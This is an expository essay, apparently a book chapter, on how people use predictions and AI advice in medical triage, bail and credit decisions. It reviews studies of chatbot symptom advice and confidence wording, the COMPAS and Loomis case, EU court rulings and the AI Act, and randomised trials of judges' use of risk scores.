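People in the control group chose the right action about as often as those with a chatbot, but were better at naming a relevant condition (their odds were 1.76 times as high). In the first row, the models nearly always named a relevant condition but chose the right action only a little over half the time, so a model can be good at working out what might be wrong and much worse at advising what to do about it.

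The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only 7 of those users mentioned further symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also matter. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

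Some of these problems have persisted in newer models. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models changed their recommendations when the patient's wording changed in clinically irrelevant ways. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In borderline cases, the advice shifted when family or friends played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care. If the man with swollen ankles adds that his wife blames last night's salty soup, the model may recommend less urgent care.

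Bean and colleagues' participants were acting out a scenario. A real patient can feel his own symptoms and may describe them better, or he may be too ill to type much. The models they used are also old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with human users and 2026 models. Newer models may not have solved the problem, since *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* (2025) tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones.

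Simulating participants is a poor substitute for repeating an experiment with real people. Bean and colleagues ran their experiment again with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario only weakly predicted how often real people chose the right action, and didn't predict at all how often real people named a relevant condition.

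### How people read the model's confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and these often indicate fairly well whether its answer is right. Users rarely see these probabilities, so they have to judge from the wording how far to trust the answer.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge whether a language model's answer is correct. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 exam or trivia questions, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. When the explanations were in the model's usual style, participants generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

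People also had trouble telling correct answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates did so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were correct.

The researchers had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Anyone who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time would look overconfident on these questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling which answers were wrong.

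In a second experiment, the explanations expressed different levels of confidence, such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The researchers looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's own probability. There, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at spotting wrong answers. They still didn't choose the right answer to the exam questions any more often, because most of them didn't know enough to improve on the model's answer. The man with swollen ankles has another option, because he can ring the hospital if the reply sounds unsure.

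Steyvers and colleagues had to match the wording to the model's confidence themselves. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models don't do this reliably on their own. Phrases such as "fairly certain" did not clearly separate high internal confidence from low, and the confidence behind a phrase changed with the kind of task and its difficulty. Training may be part of the reason. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that training on human ratings pushes models towards confident answers, probably because they seem more helpful to raters. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied heavily on confident answers in every language it tested, though the rate varied.

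### What people do with the advice

People often say they follow a chatbot's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it.

In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of people's final answers included one. So roughly half of the people whose conversation mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

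The wording of advice also affects whether people follow it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, recruited online. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

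Some participants got no advice. The others saw output from GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained further for the task. One version was biased and suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The output was either *prescriptive* ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or *descriptive* ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The table shows the factor by which the model's output multiplied the odds that a participant called the police. A value of 1 means the output had no influence.

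| Version of the model and wording | Clinicians | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, prescriptive | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Unbiased, descriptive | 1.57 | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Biased, prescriptive | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Biased, descriptive | 0.87 (not significant) | 0.99 (not significant) |

Without advice, participants showed no significant racial or religious bias. With prescriptive advice from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high when the summary said the man was Muslim. With descriptive advice from the same model, neither difference was significant.

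Participants were supposed to call the police if they believed a man might turn violent, so the descriptive wording did not leave the value judgement to them. A participant who fully accepted the flag would have done the same as one who followed the recommendation. The flag seems to have left people freer to make their own forecast, which is useful when the model's forecast is biased.

The same freedom is a drawback when the model is right. Descriptive advice from the unbiased model influenced clinicians less and had no clear influence on anyone else. The calls had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show which wording led to better decisions. Participants also read one fixed sentence per call, which is very different from a conversation with a modern chatbot.

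*Owning Decisions* points out that descriptive wording reflects values too. Someone chose to flag the risk that the man would hurt others rather than the risk that the police would hurt him.

### What a model could do differently

A better reply to the man with swollen ankles might start by asking how much weight he has gained since he came home and whether he is breathless when he lies down. His answers would improve the forecast. The reply might also ask whether anyone is with him tonight and how he feels about going back, which would help with the choice.

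In Hua and colleagues' benchmark, when the right step was to ask for more information, only 19% of replies did so as their main action, and 33.5% with the short instruction. Most often, the models advised a non-urgent visit to a doctor instead. Even when a reply includes questions, they may be hard to find. When a user wrote only that they felt dizzy, ChatGPT-5.5 put its questions at the very end, after self-care tips, a list of reasons to call 911 and some possible causes.

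These figures have some weaknesses. GPT-5.5 both helped write the cases and sorted the replies, and one of the two human reviewers who checked a sample of its sorting agreed with it only 85% of the time. The test also had no human users. But the failure to ask was common across the models, and it fits Bean and colleagues' finding that users often left out important details.

A more specific instruction can help. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua and colleagues tested three models on four cases, each beginning with a vague message. In 9 of 12 runs without an instruction, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers told the models to ask the most important questions first, this fell to 0 of 12. But the models didn't necessarily ask the right questions. One patient, who wrote that he was throwing up and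 suspected food poisoning, turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped his insulin. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or medicines. This small demonstration with scripted patients shows that the order of a conversation is easy to change, but not that patients would be safer.

People may put up with more questions than developers expect. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of studies at Google in which people discussed their own health questions with different chatbots. In the first study, 8 of 10 people preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before it answered. In the last, 130 people each tried an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version that asked for context, in random order. They rated the one that asked for context as more helpful and better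 suited to their situation. These are only ratings, however, and the researchers told participants not to act on the answers. The two versions also had different screen layouts, which may explain part of the difference in ratings.

Once it has the facts, the model could set out the choice. For the man with swollen ankles, it might write: "I'm assuming you can get to hospital tonight and that someone is with you. If you stay at home, there is a small chance you will get dangerously worse before morning. Going in now would lower that chance, but you might wait for hours and be sent home. If the risk worries you more than the wait, I'd suggest going now." Here the model states its assumptions, separates its forecast from its advice and leaves him to weigh the risk against the wait.

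He still has no way to check the forecast. It would be worse if the model's answer included a made-up figure that looked precise, such as 5 in 100, since a clear layout can make a bad estimate more convincing. If the model has no good source for a number, its answer should make that clear.

Most of this remains untested. The studies above looked mainly at questions about symptoms and circumstances. None measured whether people make better decisions when a model asks about their goals, states its assumptions or compares options.

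### The case for a direct answer

Someone who is ill and frightened may not want to be taught decision theory. In Sayres and colleagues' second study, people said they valued long, comprehensive answers, and only 1 of 10 directly answered the chatbot's questions. One participant thought they were rhetorical questions to think about. In the study with 130 people, participants rated the version that asked questions as more helpful, but had no clear preference when asked which of the two they would use next time.

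Caution can also hide good information. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) describes a realistic case in which a model gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut that to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct ones. Out of 100 questions, it would answer about 40 at most. Adding "I'm not sure" to an answer is better than refusing, because the user still gets the information. But if the model adds it to every answer, users can't use it to tell strong answers from weak ones.

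A list of options is sometimes plainly the wrong reply. If the man writes that he can't breathe lying down and his lips are blue, the model should tell him to call an ambulance. This is still a value judgement, but nearly everyone would make the same one, and he could die if he spends time considering alternatives.

So when reasonable people with the same facts would make the same choice, the model should put the action first and keep the reasons short. When they would choose differently, it can still answer directly, as long as it says what the answer depends on: "I'd go in tonight if you're on your own. If your daughter is staying and can drive you, it's reasonable to wait and call the clinic at eight." This is hardly longer than the original reply, and the man can see which fact about his life would change the advice.

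## Giving reasons for the decision

A patient whom the hospital turns down for its follow-up programme can't ignore the decision the way the man with swollen ankles can ignore a chatbot's advice. The patient therefore has a stronger claim to know the reasons.

"The model gave you 60%" is a good reason for a patient to expect that he may come back to hospital, but it doesn't explain the hospital's decision about him. A hospital that chooses patients by risk would give him a place because of the score, while one that chooses patients by how much they would benefit would refuse him despite it. Each hospital needs further reasons to get from the same score to its decision.

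### What a full justification names

A full justification would give the patient:

- the facts about him that the decision depends on
- what the programme would be likely to change for people like him
- the alternatives, including other kinds of help
- the rule that the hospital applied, and the values behind it
- a way to contest the decision, with someone who can change it.

*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes that advice is legitimate only if the adviser can justify it in a way that convinces the people being advised, and actively looks for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. It applies this standard to COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, and argues that hidden assumptions behind the score prevent relevant criticism. The search for counterarguments seems the more useful test, because a poor explanation can be convincing, and a patient who is refused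 a place may understand a fair reason and still reject it because he wanted the place.

Suppose the hospital offers follow-up wherever it lowers risk by at least 5 percentage points, and therefore refuses a patient in group A. Here is a weak justification:

> Our system assessed your risk of readmission as 60%. After careful consideration, we are unable to offer you a place on the follow-up programme.

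Here is a sound one:

> We are not offering you a place on the follow-up programme. Your record shows heart failure and five earlier admissions. Of 100 patients with records like yours, we expect about 60 to be readmitted as an emergency within 30 days without the programme, and about 57 with it. Each place costs $500, so we offer one only where we expect to prevent at least 5 readmissions per 100 patients. You are still at high risk, and we have booked you into the heart clinic on Thursday. If any of these facts are wrong, or you think regular phone calls would help you more than they help most people, please ring this number. The nurse who answers can change the decision.

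The first letter is confusing, because a 60% risk sounds like a reason to give him a place. The second gives him something to check. Suppose three of the five admissions belong to another patient with the same name, and his score without them would be 30%. If follow-up helps him as much as it helps group B, it would lower his risk by 15 points and he would qualify. He would get a place by showing that his risk is lower than the hospital thought, which he could not have guessed from the first letter.

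The hospital can write the second letter honestly only if it has good evidence for the 57%. As the earlier trial example showed, a year of data might leave the effect in group A very uncertain. The hospital should then leave out the figure and admit that it has no good evidence that the programme helps patients like him.

The patient may also accept every fact in the letter but object to the rule, perhaps because he thinks the sickest people should come first. The nurse on the phone can't settle that, so he needs to know who set the threshold and how to reach them. The model may also be at fault. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions that organisations can use to discuss whether the prediction task is legitimate and the data are suitable. If the hospital used medical costs to stand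 for illness, even a carefully argued letter would repeat that mistake.

### Deciding about one person from facts about many

Even in the sound letter, the decision about the patient is based on what happened to other people. Eric Loomis objected to a COMPAS score on this ground in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision when ruling out probation.

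Loomis argued that he had a right to an individualised sentence and that COMPAS could only compare him with a group. According to the tool's own guide, it does predict group behaviour. Wisconsin's corrections department warned that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision would score medium or high for risk of violence, even if he had never committed a violent offence.

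The usual reply is that people generalise too. A judge who expects Loomis to fail on supervision because he has failed before relies on a belief about what people with such records tend to do, without having counted how many of them fail. The court worried that decisions about treatment and supervision were often based on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice. Psychologists have compared statistical prediction with human judgement since Paul Meehl's work in the 1950s. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review of 56 years of this research, in which Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than clinicians' judgement.

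This is a strong reply to the complaint that a score leaves out facts about the person, because a judge's hunch leaves out facts too. It doesn't answer the complaint that a sentence should depend on what someone did, because a forecast, however accurate, describes what he may do later. Scholars the court quotes say judges shouldn't use risk to give anyone a longer sentence than he morally deserves. This second complaint matters much less for the follow-up programme, because the hospital isn't punishing anybody.

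The court told judges to remember that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. A group's rate is still useful for estimating one person's risk. If 60 of every 100 similar patients are readmitted, 60% is a sensible estimate for one of them until the hospital learns more about him. Further facts, such as whether he lives alone, would place him in a smaller group with a different risk. Treating him as an individual therefore means looking for such facts and letting him supply them. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases for reasons of this kind.

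Using some group facts is controversial even when it improves accuracy. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his gender into account. Men reoffend more often on average, so a tool that uses gender will give a man a higher score than a woman with the same record. The court accepted the use of gender because a tool that ignored it would misjudge both men and women. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court had rejected statistics about young people's drinking as a justification for an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The Wisconsin court avoided that precedent because Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim.

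### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a wider attack in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight applications for close study, and made seven criticisms that they think apply to all eight.

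Three of the criticisms concern problems described earlier: a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the target variable may not be what anyone cares about, and the model may be used on a different population from the one it was trained on. Wang and colleagues also argue that social outcomes are hard to predict, that technical fixes can't eliminate unequal performance between groups, and that people change their behaviour to get a better score. Their remaining criticism is that many organisations give people little chance to contest decisions, because they buy these systems to save staff time and a real appeals process would use that time up again.

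Wang and colleagues conclude that any predictive optimization system is illegitimate by default unless its developer shows how it avoids these flaws. Their central claim in an early draft was that predictive optimization is presumptively illegitimate, but in the 2024 journal version they argue that it fails "on its own terms". The later claim is easier to test, because readers can compare how these systems perform with what their developers promised on accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

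One reply is that the alternatives need justifying too. If the hospital drops its model, it still has to choose patients, and a nurse's impression of who needs help may have most of the same flaws. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, a 2019 article by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, made a version of this argument before Wang and colleagues published their paper. Mullainathan had helped study the health-cost algorithm, where changing the target variable reduced the bias, and nobody has found an equally quick way to change the habits of large numbers of doctors.

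The cost of appeals also varies. Suppose the hospital refuses all 800 patients in groups A and C, one in ten asks for a review, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 40 hours and cost $4,000 at $100 an hour, compared with the $200,000 the programme nets when it serves only group B. A system that screens millions of people for very small gains might not be able to afford reviews.

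Wang, Kapoor and their two co-authors have since signed the paper by Liu and colleagues, which keeps prediction but ties it to the effects of acting on the predictions. The New York reminders support both sides. Reminding the students least likely to renew did worse than choosing at random, much as Wang and colleagues would expect, but choosing students by the estimated effect of a reminder did better. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use a model, particularly when people can't refuse to be scored. The organisation should compare the model with whatever it would do instead, since no method of choosing patients is free of these problems.

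### What courts have required

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a score must also carry written warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that it was not developed for sentencing.

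These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and the higher court accepted this. The judge may well have been right, but the participants in Green and Chen's experiments gave risk a different weight after seeing a score and didn't seem to notice. A judge influenced by the score to choose prison could still list other factors afterwards, and the record would look much the same.

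Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. She added that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had got few answers, and that the court had turned down a brief from the company that makes it. Loomis could check the 21 answers about his history that came with the score, such as his 12 arrests, but not how much each one counted.

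European law starts instead with whether a machine made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, with safeguards. Because the prohibition covers only decisions, a company that supplies scores seems able to avoid it by saying that somebody else decides.

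The Court of Justice of the European Union largely closed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal the factors or their weights, calling them trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

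The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders relied heavily on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

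Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what the recipient does with it. A probability would count if a loan officer nearly always followed it, but might not if she weighed it seriously against other evidence. An organisation therefore can't tell whether it has automated a decision just by checking that a person signs it.

The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a later case, about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which the court dealt with the content of an explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The information she eventually got from Dun & Bradstreet suggested that her credit was very good, although the operator had received the opposite assessment.

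The court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand and use to challenge the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, a counterfactual statement of the kind described earlier. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

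This would help her find a mistake in her data or in the scoring. To judge whether the score was a good reason to refuse someone a €10 contract, she would also need to know the operator's threshold and why the operator chose it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring reasons for the decision itself. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on a system's output, so it can apply even when a human made the final decision. It covers most uses on the Act's list of high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.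 It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for Article 86, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 doesn't itself give anyone a right to a new decision. It also doesn't mention the expected effect of the action or the alternatives, so an organisation could probably comply by sending a letter that left out both.

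Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The duty to help them interpret outputs correctly is about as close as the Act comes to naming interpretation bias.

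These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, a few days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which according to the National Law Review include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028.

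It is less clear when Article 86 applies. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Article 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

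### Does human oversight work as the rules assume?

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, doubts that rules like Article 14 can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do what such policies require. A law that requires a nurse to stay aware of automation bias doesn't show her which scores are wrong. Green thinks the rules can even do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable and leaves front-line staff to take the blame for its mistakes. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and that the proposed oversight works, before using either.

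Green is right that a signature proves very little. But the experiments mostly tested people who had little information beyond the model's inputs and could only adjust an answer. The call workers in Allegheny County had more information and more power to act, and they corrected many of the score's errors. Results from one hotline can't show that review works elsewhere, but they suggest that the conditions of the job affect how well it works.

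To meet those conditions for the patient whom the hospital refused, the nurse who answers his call needs his file, the list of facts the model used, and the estimated effect of follow-up for patients like him. She also needs half an hour to look into what he tells her, and the authority to give him a place without asking the person who turned him down. If she has two minutes and can only read him the score, he has no real way to contest the decision.

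## Testing whether decisions improve

An appeal can correct the decision about one patient, but neither appeals nor the model's accuracy can show whether the hospital's decisions as a whole have improved since it bought the model. In the follow-up example, the scores are exactly right, yet with 100 places, choosing patients by score does worse than a lottery.

Accuracy affects how useful a score can be. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it would reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if she used it perfectly. A better model can increase this value, but people who misread the score or give it the wrong weight will not get the full benefit.

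### Three tests

A hospital that wants to know whether a model helps has to ask three things:

- Is the prediction accurate for this hospital's patients?
- Does showing the prediction change what staff decide?
- Do the changed decisions lead to better outcomes?

The studies of sepsis warnings that Liu and colleagues list measured different things. In the test described earlier, Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Model. Sendak and colleagues found that another system led to more treatment, which is a change in decisions. Boussina and colleagues compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced a third system and found fewer afterwards.

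An inaccurate tool can fail to improve decisions because staff who see many false alarms may start ignoring all alarms. But an accurate tool can also fail to improve decisions. In a large Swiss pilot, Behncke and colleagues randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool that suggested the programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. According to Liu and colleagues, the caseworkers largely ignored it. The tool rightly targeted the treatment effect, but the trial can't show whether its suggestions were good because so few caseworkers followed them.

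### What counts as a good decision

It's tempting to judge each decision by what happened next. But someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. To do so, they need to define four things, given here for the follow-up example:

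- The *state* is the fact that nobody knows yet, which is whether the patient would come back with follow-up and without it.
- The *signal* is the information on the screen. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each signal goes with each state.
- The *actions* are to offer a place or not.
- The *scoring rule* puts a value on each result, in this case $10,000 for preventing a readmission and minus $500 for a place.

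*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses this ideal decision-maker to set two reference points. The *baseline* is the best she can do without the signal. At the hospital that is $0, because she would offer no places (offering one to everybody would lose $100,000). The *benchmark* is the best she can do with the signal. If the screen shows each patient's risk with and without follow-up, she offers places only to group B and the hospital nets $200,000, which is the most any display of these facts can be worth to it.

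Real staff will do worse than the benchmark, and comparing the two helps to show why. Suppose the screen shows only a "high risk" flag for groups A and B. The nurses overlook the flag on 50 patients in group B and refuse places to another 40 because $500 seems a lot to them.

| | Net benefit | Loss | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal use of the full display | $200,000 | – | – |
| Ideal use of the flag | $180,000 | $20,000 | Missing information |
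| After 50 overlooked flags | $130,000 | $50,000 | Misread information |
| After 40 refusals over cost | $90,000 | $40,000 | Poor choice |

Each loss needs a different remedy. Training the nurses can't recover the first $20,000, because even nurses who use the flag perfectly can't tell group A from group B.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which all of the loss comes from missing information. Someone must decide whether to salt a car park. The scoring rule deducts 100 points if it freezes and she hasn't salted, and 10 points if she salts and it doesn't freeze. The expected low is always 5°C, but the forecast's uncertainty varies from day to day, so the chance of freezing ranges from 0.6% to 16%. Without a forecast, her best choice is never to salt, which gives an average penalty of 8.0 points a day. If a display includes the uncertainty, she can salt on the riskier days and reduce the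 average penalty to 5.7. A display of the expected temperature alone doesn't help her, however carefully she reads it, because it shows 5°C every day.

Misreading a prediction is harder to separate from choosing poorly. At the hospital, a nurse who overlooks a flag and a nurse who refuses a place because of its cost both decide "no place", so researchers would have to record the nurses' estimates as well as their decisions. Wu and colleagues then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do if she saw only the participants' answers. If those answers distinguish patients who would benefit from patients who wouldn't, the participants took in the information, and Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to how they used it.

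The method can therefore miss interpretation bias. A nurse who believes that every risk is twice what the screen shows has misread the screen, but she still ranks the patients in the right order, so the method classifies her mistake as poor use of information she had. To detect the misreading, someone has to ask her what she thinks the number means.

### When a study can't establish error

Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 experiments on decisions made with AI help. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best answer in at least one version of the experiment.

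They describe a hypothetical study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be late. Participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that is late or turn down one that is on time. They see an AI's prediction and a percentage labelled "the model's confidence in its prediction", but nobody tells them how often flights are late or exactly what the percentage measures. If they follow more wrong predictions when the screen includes an explanation, the researchers might report that explanations cause overreliance, even though an ideal decision-maker would also have had to guess what the percentage meant.

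In a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman argues that people's guesses about a vague task in an experiment aren't a good stand-in for a professional's experience, because people in an experiment have different goals and beliefs from people at work. She is answering the objection that a vague task is more realistic, since a nurse often doesn't know the base rate either. Her argument seems right, though an experiment with a vague task can still describe behaviour, such as whether a display made people agree with a model more often. It can't show that they were wrong to agree, and some of the laboratory findings on reliance described earlier have this limit.

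The benchmark also depends on the scoring rule. The hospital can write down a scoring rule for the follow-up programme, but a judge who departs from the benchmark in a bail case may hold different values from those in the rule.

### Randomising who sees the score

The most direct way to test whether a score changes decisions is to show it in some cases, chosen at random, and hide it in the others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history to score the risk that he will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against *cash bail*, money he must deposit before the court will release him.

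The researchers count two kinds of error: releasing without bail someone who then offends, and requiring bail from someone who would not have offended without it. Nobody can observe the second kind, because the judge required bail. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which outcomes are recorded.

Random assignment gets round it. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and these are the results (the numbers are invented):

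| | Released without bail | Stayed out of trouble | Offended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Judge with the score | 72 | 58 | 14 |

Let *H* be the number in each group who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. *H* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because people were assigned to them at random. The judge makes 14 errors of the first kind with or without the score, but errors of the second kind fall from *H* − 56 without it to *H* − 58 with it. The judge therefore makes two fewer errors with the score, whatever *H* is.

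In the real trial, which covered 1,891 hearings in the interim data, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the PSA and 75.5% with it. So the PSA changed some decisions, but the error rate stayed the same. The researchers also estimated that replacing the judge with the recommendation would have led to significantly more errors for missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by requiring bail from people who didn't need it.

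This measure counts requiring bail as correct if the defendant would offend without it, even if bail wouldn't stop him. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the Dane County study, object to ignoring whether bail would make a difference. They propose scoring decisions by what would happen under each option, which allows for bail that has no effect or backfires. The Dane County finding is therefore only that the PSA didn't help the judge identify risky defendants, not that it didn't help at all.

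Imai and colleagues also ran a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with a sample of 9,855 cases. The judges made this first decision from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained everything the judges had seen. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the PSA, and 23.6% when they did.

The paper's figures imply that about 16% of defendants in the group without the PSA were arrested or cited for a new crime within two years, compared with about 17% in the group with it. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The judges released more people without bail with no clear rise in crime, though an increase of up to about 2 percentage points remains possible. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to the extra releases.

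The two trials also show that the effect of a score depends on what judges do without it. The PSA recommended something stricter than simple release in roughly a third of cases in both places. Without it, the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, required bail in 25% of cases, while the Utah judges required bail or kept the defendant in jail in more than 80%. The tool was therefore harsher than the Dane County judge but more lenient than the Utah judges. A court considering using it can't assume that results from another state will apply.

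### How many cases come with a score

In Dane County, a single judge saw the PSA on every other case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this design may lead to a wrong estimate of what would happen if the judge saw the PSA on every case. People like to be consistent, so a judge who gets a score on only half the cases may decide all of them in the usual way and give the score little weight.

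Suppose a score recommends bail in 20 of every 100 cases where the judge would otherwise refuse it, and the two never disagree in the other direction. In a trial that shows the score in half the cases, the judge follows it in half of these disagreements. If the court showed the score in every case, the judge would follow it in 80% of them. The trial would therefore measure 10 extra bail decisions per 100 cases with a score, but full adoption would produce 16.

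The trial can also exaggerate the score's influence. If a judge can act on only so many "high risk" warnings, halving the number of warnings may make each one more effective. A judge who sees that the score is sometimes wrong may also begin to discount it, in which case the result depends on how many mistakes came up during the trial.

Raji and Liu tested these ideas by simulating judges with the Dane County data. In the simulation, varying how many scored cases each judge saw changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women defendants and hardly at all for white men. This shows how large the problem could be if judges behaved as the simulation assumes, but it isn't evidence that they do.

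An alternative is to randomise the decision-makers, so that some see the score on every case and others never do. This is closer to how an organisation would use a score, but it needs many decision-makers. With one judge in each group, nobody could separate the effect of the score from the difference between the two judges.

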